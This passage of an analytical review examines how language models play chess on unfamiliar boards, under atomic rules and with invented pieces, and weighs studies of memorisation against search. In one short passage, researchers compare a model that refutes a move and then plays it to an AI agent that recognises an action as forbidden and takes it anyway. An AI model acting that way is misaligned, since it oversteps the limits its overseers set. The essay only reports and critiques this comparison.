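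### Other explanations for the fall

#### Harder boards

The three sets differ in much more than familiarity. Random boards have fewer pawns, uneven material, exposed kings and many pieces under attack, so one careless move can lose a queen. Pleiss and colleagues accept that their study can't separate these differences from the effect of familiarity, and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They argue that the problem can't be avoided with commercial models, because a position has to be built differently to fall outside the record of human games.

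The paper gives several replies to the suggestion that difficulty explains the results. One is the comparison with random play, but that measures how much an average legal move worsens the position, and a position where the average move is bad can still be easy, for instance if a queen can be taken for free. The paper also cites Leela, which never made an illegal move and played far better than the language models on every set. Leela's play shows that good moves can be found on random boards, though its average loss went up as well. Its lack of illegal moves is not evidence either way, because an engine considers only legal moves.

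Their best reply is the set of unrecorded positions. These have nearly full material and few checks, yet GPT-5's illegal-move rate at minimal effort was seven times as high on them as on common positions. Random play leaves pieces undefended, which makes good moves harder to find, but it has much less effect on whether a move is legal. The higher rate of illegal moves is therefore hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

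#### Turning the board around

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to change how a position is written without changing how its pieces relate to each other. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 500 positions after removing all the pawns. They rotated each board by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 went to h8, and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate both versions in centipawns. Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't affect play, so the two evaluations should agree.

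The models rarely gave similar evaluations to a board and its rotated version. Even the most consistent model's evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared a legal rotated board illegal, and these refusals count as failures, so the low figure includes both wrong and missing evaluations. In 223 pairs, the original board allowed castling and the rotated one did not, although Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally.

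The experiment tested how models evaluate positions rather than how they choose moves, and a board with no pawns is unusual even before rotation. But it shows that models can handle an unfamiliar arrangement badly even when it is no harder than the original. The same method would work for testing whether models choose legal moves. Without pawns and castling, every legal move on the original board has exactly one counterpart on the rotated board, so a model that applied the rules should have the same legal-move rate on both.

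#### Reading the position

A related worry is that the models have trouble reading the FEN string. The FEN of a common position may consist of a few tokens that the model has seen many times, while a random board probably breaks into small, unfamiliar fragments. Pleiss and colleagues answer that needing familiar fragments to read a fully specified board is itself a failure to generalise. That is partly fair, but it still matters which ability failed, because a model that misreads the board may know all the rules, and a clearer description might fix the problem. The researchers suggest testing this with a more direct encoding of the board.

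#### Ambiguous moves and broken answers

A random board may give one side three or four knights, so a move written in standard notation is more likely to be ambiguous, and a model could lose credit for a legal move that it wrote badly. Coordinate notation avoids this problem. Every answer contained both forms, so Pleiss and colleagues could score the moves again using the coordinates. Each GPT model still had its lowest legal-move rate and its highest loss on random boards.

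The notation affects how often models make illegal moves, but neither form is easier for every model. Across all three sets, GPT-5's illegal-move rate at minimal effort was 33.8% in standard notation and 29.7% in coordinate notation, while GPT-3.5's was 74.7% in standard notation and 80.3% in coordinate notation. At moderate effort, the notation made almost no difference to GPT-5's results on random boards.

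Some of Claude's failures may have nothing to do with chess, because 14.4% of its answers were malformed, with the text cut off. Some of these answers may still contain a readable move, since the requested format puts the move first. The effect would remain even in the worst case. If the 14.4% applies to all 1,500 of Claude's answers, 216 were malformed. If all 216 were on random boards and counted as illegal, 144 of the other 284 answers on those boards, or about half, would still be illegal.

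#### No human players

People might also play worse on random boards, but the researchers tested no human players. They concede that this weakens their results on move quality, since anyone would probably need longer to find a good move on such a board. Epoch AI's puzzles allow a partial comparison because they come from games that begin with six random moves by each side, much like the unrecorded positions. Epoch AI's human players took two to seven minutes per puzzle on average and still missed at least a quarter of the best moves. But nobody tested the same players on equally hard puzzles from familiar positions, so their scores don't show how much unfamiliarity worsened their play.

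On legality, Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect checks on a simplified board. Replacing the usual piece symbols with letters slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1%. The comparison is relevant because many of the models' illegal moves involve a check. However, finding a legal reply to a check takes more than spotting it, and the players were not asked to find one on a board with twenty scattered pieces. Giving club players the 270 random boards with a check, and a few minutes for each, would be an easy way to find out whether GPT-5's 21.9% is unusually bad.

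## Changed rules: atomic chess and invented piece moves

The rules of ordinary chess were enough to find a legal move on the random boards. Once a rule changes, part of what a model learned from ordinary chess is wrong. Horde was a first example, but Mészáros and colleagues had no way to explain its new objective to a chess-trained transformer. With a general-purpose model, researchers can state the new rule in the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

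### Captures and kings in atomic chess

The German Internet Chess Server introduced atomic chess in 1995, and Lichess added it in 2015. According to Lichess's rules page, *Atomic*, every capture causes an explosion on the square where it happens. The explosion removes the captured and capturing pieces, even if they are pawns, and all other pieces of either colour except pawns on the eight surrounding squares.

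A player who blows up the enemy king wins at once, even while in check. Ordinary checkmate wins too. No player may make a capture that blows up their own king, so a king can never capture anything. The two kings may also stand next to each other, and neither is then in check, because capturing one would blow up the other. These rules change which moves are legal in both directions:

| Move | Ordinary chess | Atomic chess |
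|---|---|---|
| King takes an undefended piece | legal | illegal |
| Another piece captures next to its own king | usually legal | illegal |
| King steps next to the enemy king | illegal | usually legal |
| Player ignores a check to blow up the enemy king | no equivalent | legal, and wins |

Suppose White has a bishop on b3 and a queen on d4, and an undefended black knight stands on d5. In ordinary chess, White wins a piece by taking the knight with the bishop. In atomic chess, the same capture removes the knight, the bishop and also the queen, because it is next to d5. By the usual piece values, White loses material worth twelve pawns in exchange for material worth three. If the position was level before, the Lichess formula gives White about a 3.5% chance of winning afterwards, a Win% loss of more than 46 points. This estimate is rough because neither the piece values nor the formula comes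 from atomic games.

The value of the capture depends on which pieces are near d5. Taking the knight would win the game immediately if the black king stood on e6, but it would be illegal if White's king stood on e4. With nothing else near d5, White would trade a bishop for a knight. It hardly matters whether the knight is defended, because the capturing bishop is gone before Black can recapture it.

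Familiar openings can lose just as quickly. After `1. Nf3`, the reply `d5` is good in ordinary chess but loses by force in atomic chess. White plays `2. Ne5`, threatening to take the pawn on f7 and blow up the king next to it. If Black moves that pawn, the knight goes to d7. Black can't capture it there because the explosion would reach the king on e8. White then takes the bishop on f8, which blows up the king. A model that only recalled ordinary openings could lose by move four without making an illegal move.

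### Positions where the usual move loses

Co and Konuganti built a test from conflicts like these and described it in four workshop papers in 2026. They took 200 positions from Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In every position, the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played each position under both sets of rules, and Co and Konuganti measured the Win% loss using reference evaluations for each set.

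Both models' mean Win% loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under ordinary rules on the same positions. More reasoning effort reduced the loss under atomic rules but did not eliminate the difference. Performance collapsed when the prompt did not state the atomic rule.

The collapse means that the models were not just playing ordinary chess when they had the rule. They evidently used it to avoid many of the blunders. If the shortened prompt still named atomic chess, the collapse also suggests that the models couldn't recall or use the rules without help. If the prompt didn't name it, they had no reason to play anything but ordinary chess, so the collapse doesn't show whether they remembered the rules.

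Because the positions are identical under both sets of rules, some of the explanations that complicated the random boards don't apply. A model that can't read the FEN string should do badly both times, and the number of pieces and the exposure of the kings don't change. A model does have to keep one more rule in mind in atomic chess, as GPT-4 did when judging openings with swapped knights and bishops.

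#### How often did the models fall for the usual move?

A ratio of two mean losses doesn't show how often a model played the tempting move. Suppose that this move costs 40 percentage points under atomic rules, and that a model otherwise loses as much per move as it does in ordinary chess. If the ordinary loss is 5 points and the model plays the tempting move in a share *h* of the positions, then

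atomic loss = 5 + 35*h*

A ratio of 2.1 means an atomic loss of 10.5 points, so *h* is about 16%. The answer changes a lot with the ordinary loss:

| Assumed ordinary loss | *h* at a ratio of 2.1 | *h* at a ratio of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 51% |
| 2 points | 6% | 19% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the same range of ratios could come from models that seldom mistakenly play the usual move or from one that plays it half the time. A model that is better at ordinary chess also gets a higher ratio for the same number of atomic blunders. The share of answers that match the best ordinary move would be the most direct evidence of habit. Choosing some other bad move would also raise a model's ratio, but that mistake might have nothing to do with ordinary chess.

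#### What the filter does

Co and Konuganti call the selection criterion in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* "variant divergence". Researchers can adjust it to require a milder or sharper conflict between the two sets of rules. Without this filter, the comparison hid the effect.

That makes sense, because the same move is often good in both games. If no capture is possible and no king is in danger, a sensible developing move may be fine in either. Suppose the rules conflict sharply in 5% of positions and a model loses an extra 20 points there. Its average loss over all positions rises by only one point, which would be easy to miss. But over 40 moves, if the conflicts occur independently, the model would have about an 87% chance of facing at least one such position, and one may be enough to lose the game.

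The filtered result therefore describes how the models handle conflicts with habit, and is weak evidence of their average play in atomic chess. It does not show that they play atomic chess 2.1 to 4.6 times as badly as ordinary chess.

The filter also makes the comparison less even than the identical positions suggest. It selects positions where the best move in ordinary chess is terrible in atomic chess. If that move usually looks natural, such as taking an undefended piece, the ordinary version of each position is easy and the atomic version contains a trap. Ordinary chess also has traps, such as a free pawn whose capture loses the queen three moves later. Testing the models on those would show how much of the gap comes from traps in general. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are only moderate players of ordinary chess, so they probably fall for quite a few of them.

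The source of the positions also matters. A board from an ordinary game looks familiar, while one from an atomic game often has gaps where explosions removed several pieces at once, which might help a model identify the game. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti say their positions come from atomic games and report the same range of ratios. If those ratios come from a separate count, the models' trouble does not depend on the board looking like ordinary chess.

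### Moves refuted and then played

Co and Konuganti also read the reasoning that the models wrote before moving and matched the mistakes to parts of the task, such as working out the board after a move, recognising that the game has ended, and choosing between moves. They put the most stress on a pattern they call "unpropagated refutation", in which the model correctly works out that a move fails under atomic rules and then plays it anyway.

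In the earlier example of the bishop on b3, a trace might propose the capture on d5, notice that the explosion would also remove White's queen, consider a few other moves, and then answer with the capture anyway. The model could not have noticed the danger to the queen without understanding the rule. Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, therefore distinguish this failure from ignorance of the rule, which the prompt stated in full.

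The researchers suggest that a model plays a move it has just rejected because it has memorised a way of playing, which they call "policy-level memorization". The model need not be able to recite any particular game, but its habit of taking undefended pieces is strong enough to override what it has just worked out. This explanation fits the traces well, though others do too.

One possibility is that the model loses track of its own analysis. After several hundred words about other moves, it may return to the capture and evaluate it again under ordinary rules, leaving out the explosion. Habit would still be involved, but the weakness would be in carrying conclusions forward, and asking the model to list its rejected moves before answering might fix it. Another possibility is that the model rated every alternative as worse. A large Win% loss means that a better move existed, but the model may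 have missed it or rated it too low.

It is also possible that the model settled on the capture from the start and produced the analysis without using it. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of recent chess studies and found only five that examined whether stated reasoning matches the process behind a decision. They warn that a strong move is not in itself evidence of search. Similarly, a bad move after a correct calculation in the atomic traces doesn't prove that the model can't calculate.

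Chess traces are full of squares and moves, which can make them look more like calculation than they are. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that language models' explanations contained more explicit coordinates and move notation than most of the human sources. Its score for this detail measures how concrete a text is, and a concrete explanation may still be wrong or unrelated to the model's choice.

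The trace evidence would be much stronger if it included the share of atomic blunders in which the model had already refuted the move, and how often the same thing happens under ordinary rules. If the models also reject bad moves and then play them in ordinary chess, the failure is a general weakness in using their own reasoning, and the changed rule only gives it more chances to cause blunders.

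Co and Konuganti compare these cases to an AI agent that recognises an action as forbidden and takes it anyway. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both involve a correct warning that doesn't change what the model does. But most atomic blunders, such as needlessly losing a queen, are bad moves that the rules allow. A closer parallel would be a model that notices a capture would blow up its own king, which the rules forbid, and submits it anyway.

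### Ordinary judgement and public atomic games

A model could apply the explosion rule perfectly and still play badly if it misjudges the resulting positions. In ordinary chess, a queen is usually valued at three knights, and a king is usually safer behind other pieces. In atomic chess, a weaker piece that can capture next to the enemy king may be worth more than a queen elsewhere, and pieces crowded around a king put it in danger because capturing one of them would blow up the king too.

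*EngineLab*, by Gu and Yuan, measured how much such judgements change between variants. It gave game-playing agents different combinations of 11 strategic features and had them compete in seven chess variants. It measured each feature's importance with the Banzhaf index, which reflects how often adding the feature turns a losing combination into a winning one. Six of the 11 features helped in some variants and hurt in others, and the most important feature differed in five of the seven. The paper does not present these agents as language models, but the result applies to anyone who uses judgement from ordinary chess in a new variant. Part of the atomic gap may therefore come from poor evaluation rather than from forgetting about explosions. The clearest evidence against this explanation is the blunders that a single capture reveals, because anyone who pictures the board after the explosion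 can see what went wrong.

Both models may also have seen atomic chess in training. Players finished 4.9 million atomic games on Lichess in 2021 alone, and the site makes its variant games public. Its rules page also links to opening lessons, endgame studies, puzzles and videos. Seeing this material probably would have helped the models, so a rule that nobody had played before might produce a larger gap. But atomic games are a small part of the chess on the internet, and a model trained on both kinds of chess will have seen ordinary captures far more often.

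Good atomic play would not prove that a model had worked out the consequences of the rule, because it could have remembered, for example, that `1. Nf3 d5` loses. The selected positions reduce this problem, since a memorised opening is of little use in the middle of a game, but remembering broader atomic patterns could still help. Testing models on an invented rule would avoid the problem.

### Tests with invented pieces

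Researchers have studied invented piece moves in several ways, but nobody appears to have published the most direct test, in which a current general-purpose model learns how a new piece moves and must then produce legal moves without being given a list of them.

#### Inferring the rule from a game

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to infer secret rules from game records instead of playing. The models read records of short games, typically 10 to 12 moves long, and had to describe how each piece moved. Every game had eight kinds of piece, four with normal rules, such as moving one square in any direction, and four with invented special rules. There were six possible rules of each type and therefore 15 ways to choose four, so the researchers made 15 × 15 = 225 records. The boards were 8 to 15 squares wide,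 and each piece appeared at least three times.

Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length before answering, scored 55–65% on one of the special rules. The corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes models worse at discovering hidden rules. They attribute this to poorly chosen intermediate questions, wrong answers to those questions, and stopping at the wrong point.

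The gap between normal and special rules fits well with models recalling familiar pieces, since a model that sees a piece move diagonally can guess "bishop" from very little evidence. But three examples may be too few to identify an unfamiliar rule. One of the special pieces moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. If it moves one square forward and then diagonally forward, it lands where a knight would. If the examples show only short moves like this, "knight" could be a sensible answer, even though it is scored as wrong.

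The scoring may also have added errors. GPT-4o judged whether each description matched the true rule, with a majority vote over three attempts, but two descriptions can be worded differently and allow the same moves. For example, the special piece's moves up the board always end on a neighbouring file, so a model could describe them correctly without mentioning a diagonal step. Comparing the squares each description allows would avoid disputes about wording.

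The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also uneven. Two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters and a third was Grok-3-Mini, so size may account for part of their weakness. Size is less likely to explain the poor score of o3, which was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. The result can be reconciled with Co and Konuganti's finding that more reasoning helped in atomic chess, because the tasks were very different. Their models were given the rule and had to work out its consequences, whereas the models here had to guess the rule from a handful of moves.

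#### Playing with the new pieces

Lunt (2025), in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, had models play Fantastical Chess, which has invented pieces such as an Alchemist that can blow up other pieces. Lunt designed the game for a small experiment with friends and family. Four OpenAI models, a group of human players and a program that moved at random all played one another once. With the usual points for wins and draws, the maximum score was 5.

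| Player | Ordinary chess | Fantastical Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 | 1 |
| Random player | 1 | 1 |

The models did no worse in the new game than in ordinary chess, although Lunt had expected them to because they had no memorised strategies for it. GPT-5 scored the same in both. Lunt attributes this to GPT-5 not having memorised enough ordinary chess to benefit from it. In one ordinary game, GPT-5 repeatedly tried and failed to checkmate with queen and knight before winning by promoting a pawn.

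The experiment is too small to show that new pieces make no difference. Each pair played only one game, so a single result can move a player's score by a full point, which is as much as GPT-4.1 gained in Fantastical Chess. The scores are also relative, as in *Game Arena*, and the humans are a weak baseline because most were beginners and several had never played chess before.

The prompt also included the rules, earlier board positions and a list of the legal moves. As with Qwen3-8B in *ChessArena*, this list could hide any trouble the models had working out which moves were legal.

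#### Writing the rules as a program

A model can also turn the rules into code and leave the choice of moves to a search program. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) includes a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, played with infantry, cavalry and generals, in which each player tries to capture the other's general. A tree search beat a random player from both sides without losing a game. Researchers can check the rules separately from the quality of play by comparing the code's legal moves with the true ones before any game begins.

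In the same work, the model was asked about the rules of Trike, an abstract board game from 2020, and replied that it did not reliably know them. But when it had to write a program for the game without being given the rules, it produced confident but wrong rules in all five attempts. A comprehension check before a chess test could miss this kind of problem, and may have done so with GPT-4 and the swapped pieces.

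### Inverted rules in other games

Of the published tests that reverse a rule, the closest to these chess tests uses SET, a card game in which three cards match if each attribute is the same on all of them or different on all of them. Wu and colleagues reversed this requirement for the number of symbols, and GPT-4's accuracy with step-by-step prompting fell from 100% to 61%.

More recent models still do worse when the rules change, although the drop is much smaller for the best ones. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), models read the final board of a game and named the winner under normal or inverted rules. Under the inverted rules, four in a row lost in Connect Four, and the player with fewer boxes won in Dots and Boxes. When the models received the boards as text, inverting the rules lowered their average accuracy from 69.22% to 58.62%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 94.83% to 90.42%.

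There are two possible winners, so a model that ignores the inversion gives the wrong answer whenever it reads the board correctly. If *n* is the share of boards on which GPT-5.2 used the old rule, and its accuracy was otherwise unchanged, then

0.9042 = 0.9483(1 − *n*) + 0.0517*n*

This gives an *n* of about 5%. The same calculation for the average of all models gives about 28%. The estimate is rough, partly because the Connect Four board in the printed prompt has four in a row for both players, one on each diagonal. If the test contained more boards like that, some questions had no correct answer under either rule. Naming a winner is also a single step, whereas chess players have to apply a changed rule to every move they consider.

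### A test with a longer knight move

A small change to the knight would make a cleaner test. Let it jump three squares one way and one to the side, instead of two and one, with every other rule unchanged. A knight on g1 then has these moves:

| Knight on g1 | On an empty board | At the start of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | e2, f3, h3 | f3, h3 |
| Longer move | d2, f4, h4 | f4, h4 |

At the start, White's knights cannot move to e2 or d2 because White's own pawns are there. An ordinary knight move always ends on a square of the opposite colour, while the longer move always ends on the same colour, so the two moves can never reach the same destination from a given square. If a model plays the ordinary knight move from memory, that move is therefore illegal wherever the knight stands. The answers should be in coordinate notation, because `Nf3` might be legal for another knight.

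White still has 20 legal first moves, so the change barely affects how hard it is to find one. On an empty board, however, the longer knight averages about 4.4 moves per square, compared with 5.25 for the ordinary knight, and it can only reach squares of the colour it starts on. It is probably a weaker piece, so legality is easier to compare between the two versions than move quality.

The prompt should give the position as FEN, state the rule, and ask for a knight move without listing the legal ones. If any move were allowed, a model could play `d4` and score full marks without using the new rule, as the chess-trained transformer mostly did from Chess960 starts. The comprehension check could ask where a knight on e4 can go on an empty board (b3, b5, d1, d7, f1, f7, h3 and h5). Asking this in the same conversation, before some moves and after others, would show whether the model could still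 recall the rule when it played.

Illegal answers would then be easy to interpret. A model that often answers `g1f3` is using the old knight move, while one that names squares a knight can't reach under either rule has probably misread the board or miscounted. Unreadable answers need to be counted separately. A model that ignored the new rule would have a legal-move rate of 0%, whereas in the yes-or-no task with swapped knights and bishops it may have scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

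A separate comparison could test the effect of the piece's name. One version would keep the name "knight" and the letter N, and another would use an unfamiliar name and letter. If the model did much better with the new name, the word "knight" was probably leading it to use the old move. A third version could describe the ordinary knight move in unusual words, to measure how much the extra instruction hurts performance when the move itself hasn't changed. Chess-variant players already know the three-and-one jumper as the camel, so a jump chosen at random for each test would be less likely to appear in the training data.

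## What the tests have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main tests. Arrows point from the ordinary condition to the changed one, and a dash means there is no figure to compare. Legality means the legal-move rate unless the cell gives another measure.

| Change | Source | Task | Model | Legality | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty popular openings | *Game Arena* | Full games | 11 general-purpose models | – | Relative rating: no clear change in ranking |
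| Knights and bishops swapped | Wu and colleagues | Judge whether an opening is legal | GPT-4, step by step | Correct judgements: 87.8% → 53.6% | – |
| Chess960 | Mészáros and colleagues | Full games | Chess-trained transformer | 99.92% → 99.36% | Rating against the same engines: about 240 points lower |
| Horde | Mészáros and colleagues | Full games | Chess-trained transformer | 99.92% → 95.96% | Score against engines: 61% → 15% |
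| Only kings, knights and rooks | Mészáros and colleagues | One move | Chess-trained transformer | 100% → 90.2% | Engine's best move: 56.3% → 2.0% |
| Unrecorded positions | Pleiss and colleagues | One move | GPT-5, minimal effort | 97.0% → 79.0% | Centipawn loss of legal moves: 26 → 292 |
| Unrecorded positions | Pleiss and colleagues | One move | GPT-5, moderate effort | 100% → 100% | Same measure: 9 → 70 |
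| Random boards | Pleiss and colleagues | One move | GPT-5, minimal effort | 97.0% → 35.0% | Same measure: 26 → 537 |
| Random boards | Pleiss and colleagues | One move | GPT-5, moderate effort | 100% → 87.6% | Same measure: 9 → 186 |
| Atomic chess | Co and Konuganti | One move | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | – | Win% loss: 2.1 to 4.6 times as high |
| Invented piece moves | Jin and colleagues | Infer the rules from game records | Eight general-purpose models | Rules identified: over 90% of normal ones, at most 65% for one special one | – |

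Move quality fell in every test that measured it against a fixed standard, but the share of legal moves did not always fall with it. The chess-trained transformer kept most of its ability to make legal moves even where the moves it chose were very poor. GPT-5 at minimal effort became much worse at both making legal moves and choosing good ones.

### What four explanations predict

| Explanation | Legality | Quality of legal moves | Effect of more reasoning |
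|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised openings | Hardly changes | Worse in the first moves only | Makes up for missing openings |
| Wider pattern recall | Worse on unfamiliar boards, if the model also relies on patterns to find legal moves | Worse wherever the board looks unfamiliar | Helps less on less familiar boards |
| Incomplete knowledge of the rules | Worse wherever the missing rule applies, on familiar boards too | Hardly changes | Does not help |
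| Search | Hardly changes | Worse only as far as the positions are harder | Helps on every kind of board |

One model can do several of these things at once, so a result that supports one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

Memorised openings help explain why models do so well on common positions, where even GPT-5 at minimal effort loses only 26 centipawns per legal move. They explain little of the results in the other tests. The chess-trained transformer's rating fell in Chess960 even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for it, and a random board has no opening to remember. *Game Arena* can't distinguish memorisation from search, because a model could have kept its place in the ranking either by memorising all twenty openings or by calculating from the start.

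Wider pattern recall fits nearly every row of the first table, but this is weak support because nobody has an independent measure of how familiar a position is to a model, so almost any fall in performance can count in its favour. Specific wrong answers are more convincing than averages. The chess-trained transformer opened with `d4` or `c4` from 72% of the Chess960 starts, which looks very much like habit. The average losses in atomic chess don't provide this kind of evidence.

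Some results fit pattern recall less well. GPT-5 at moderate effort gave a legal move in all 500 unrecorded positions. And one of the six "normal" rules in the test by Jin and colleagues, a move of exactly two squares diagonally, belongs to no piece in ordinary chess. The records used all six rules equally often. If a model identified 90% of the normal rules overall, and *p* is its success rate on this one, then even with a perfect score on the other five

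(5 + *p*) / 6 = 0.9

so *p* is at least 40%. Models can evidently infer some unfamiliar moves, and the special rules may have been hard because they were complicated.

If a model doesn't know a rule, its errors should occur mainly where that rule applies, whatever the board looks like. GPT-5 must have known the rule about check and failed to apply it, even though nearly all its illegal moves at moderate effort were on boards with a check. On the 17 unrecorded positions with a check, it gave 11 illegal answers at minimal effort (64.7%, against 27.5% on the other unrecorded positions) and none at moderate effort. More reasoning can't supply a rule that a model has never learned.

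Pattern recall and incomplete knowledge of the rules are harder to tell apart in the models that don't reason. A model that ignored check would do well on common positions and badly on random boards, and so would a model that relied on recalled patterns. Familiar positions with a check, such as the Sicilian after `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+`, would separate the two, because a model that relied on patterns should answer the check easily and one that ignored check should not.

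Models also make illegal moves in ordinary chess. Liu and colleagues found that, without a list of legal moves to choose from, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a legal move in 68.4% of positions and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 63.7%. Many of these positions came from the middle of games between weak players, so they too may have been unfamiliar to the models.

A model that searches should play better with more computation, and the gains are large. Reasoning cut the loss on GPT-5's legal moves by about 65% on both common positions and random boards, and a tree search helped the chess-trained network MAV about as much in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Reasoning also made GPT-5's moves legal more often, but this is weaker evidence of search, because a model can use the extra text to work out where the pieces are and whether its king is under attack without comparing moves. The lower loss on its legal moves is harder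 to explain this way, though a model that reads the board correctly will also recognise more patterns.

If the models search, they should also lose little beyond what the added difficulty explains, and the atomic chess results count against this. Co and Konuganti found that a gap remained even with more reasoning, and that the models sometimes played a move they had just refuted. A player who compared the results of its candidate moves would not do that unless every other move looked worse. For the other tests, nobody has measured the added difficulty well enough to subtract it. Worse play in Chess960, where the best move can be harder to find, therefore fits both search and pattern recall.

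### Why the chess-trained transformer breaks fewer rules

The chess-trained transformer gave legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960, while GPT-5 at minimal effort did so on only 35.0% of random boards. Much of this gap is because the two tests used very different boards.

#### The boards

A Chess960 position is fairly ordinary after a strong engine has played the first ten moves. The boards with only kings, knights and rooks are more comparable to random boards, and 9.8% of the network's moves on them were illegal. Black has only a king on these boards, so White can't be in check or have pinned pieces. The network's errors must have been more basic, such as moving a rook through a knight or putting the two kings side by side.

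GPT-5 at minimal effort made 325 illegal moves on the 500 random boards. Even if it failed on all 270 boards with a check, it must also have failed on at least 55 of the other 230, or 24%. Checks therefore explain much of the difference between GPT-5 and the chess-trained transformer, but GPT-5 still did worse on boards without them. At moderate effort, GPT-5's illegal-move rate on random boards without a check was 0.9%, less than a tenth of the transformer's rate on its strangest boards. The two sets of boards are not equally hard, so the exact ratio means little, but it is no longer obvious that the transformer has learned the rules better.

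#### Training

Mészáros and colleagues trained their network to read a FEN string and give a move, using 10 million steps of 256 positions each, or 2.56 billion positions in total. GPT-5's training data are secret, but they probably contained far fewer examples of exactly this task.

Tang tested one model before and after chess training, which gives more direct evidence that such practice matters. Given one try, RedPajama 3B produced a legal move in 19.3% of checkmate-puzzle positions. ChessGPT-Base, the same model after further training on chess games, puzzles and websites, did so in 83.7%, and its share of best moves rose from 1.2% to 27.9%. The much smaller KinGPT did even better when its training data contained enough puzzles, so practice seems to matter more than size here. The puzzles use ordinary positions, however, so the gain might not carry over to random boards.

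The larger network learned to give legal moves in ordinary puzzles first, and only later in puzzles of the kinds missing from its training data. By the end of training, it was almost perfect on both. A general-purpose model that answers immediately may resemble this network partway through training, when it was fairly reliable on familiar boards but not yet on others. This is a guess, because nobody can follow GPT-5's training in the same way.

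#### Notation

The network receives every position as 77 symbols, enough for one per square and 13 for the remaining information. GPT-5 receives an ordinary FEN string, which varies in length.

The network's answers are also more restricted. It chooses among 1,968 moves, a number that can be reconstructed from the geometry of the board. A queen has 1,456 possible moves on an empty board, counted over all 64 starting squares, and a knight has 336. Promotions add 22 pawn moves for each side, with four choices of new piece:

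1,456 + 336 + 2 × 22 × 4 = 1,968

The network therefore can't give an unreadable answer or a move that no piece could ever make. But this restriction explains very little of the network's success. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice from this list would be legal only 1.5% of the time.

Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 only with FEN, so it is unknown how much the input notation hurts its play. In weaker models the prompt can matter a lot. The engine's evaluation of a position has no bearing on which moves are legal, but when Tang added it to the prompt, RedPajama's legal-move rate fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, while that of OpenLLaMA, a model of the same size trained on the same text, rose from 5.5% to 20.0%.

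#### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is the only cause that these results isolate, because GPT-5 was tested on random boards with the same model, prompt and positions at different effort levels. It made legal moves much more often at higher effort. The chess-trained transformer writes nothing before it moves, so legal play doesn't require written reasoning. Enough practice can evidently train a network to find legal moves without it, and GPT-5 seems to use reasoning to make up for having had less practice.

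Disabling extended thinking did not always stop Claude Opus 4.6 from reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues asked it for only a formatted answer, but on 200 of the 500 random boards it reasoned in ordinary text until it reached the 1,024-token limit. This happened on one unrecorded position and no common ones. Most of these answers counted as illegal because they contained no usable move, so the token limit explains part of Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards. Without the cut-off answers, that rate falls from 72.0% to 54.3%, although the remaining boards may be easier.

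Training and effort probably explain most of the contrast, and the many checks on random boards probably make it look larger. Running the chess-trained transformer on the 500 random boards would test this. It would take little work, because Mészáros and colleagues have released their network and Pleiss and colleagues their data. If the network stayed above 90%, the boards could not be the main reason for GPT-5's failures. If it fell to around 50%, much of the contrast would disappear.

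### Do altered tasks demand something extra?

A model may fail a changed task because the change requires another skill, not because it lacks the ability that researchers wanted to test. Psychologists have argued about this problem in letter puzzles. In the original version, if `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, then `i j k l` should become `i j k m`. The changed version shuffles the alphabet, so if the alphabet begins `x y l k w b`, the same rule turns `x y l k` into `x y l w`.

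Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 on puzzles that combined a shuffled alphabet with steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types, while 121 students still did well. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's success on ordinary puzzles probably came from its training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also forces a model to work out each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to find the letters' positions, and it then solved the puzzles about as well as people did. In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added a control in which they told the same system not to run code. Its accuracy was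 22.5%, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped, but much less than code did.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, not its position in the alphabet. GPT-4 passed their comprehension checks, naming the next letter every time and the previous one in at least 97% of cases. In a different puzzle, a grid of digits with one missing, they moved the gap from its usual corner. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it understood the new format.

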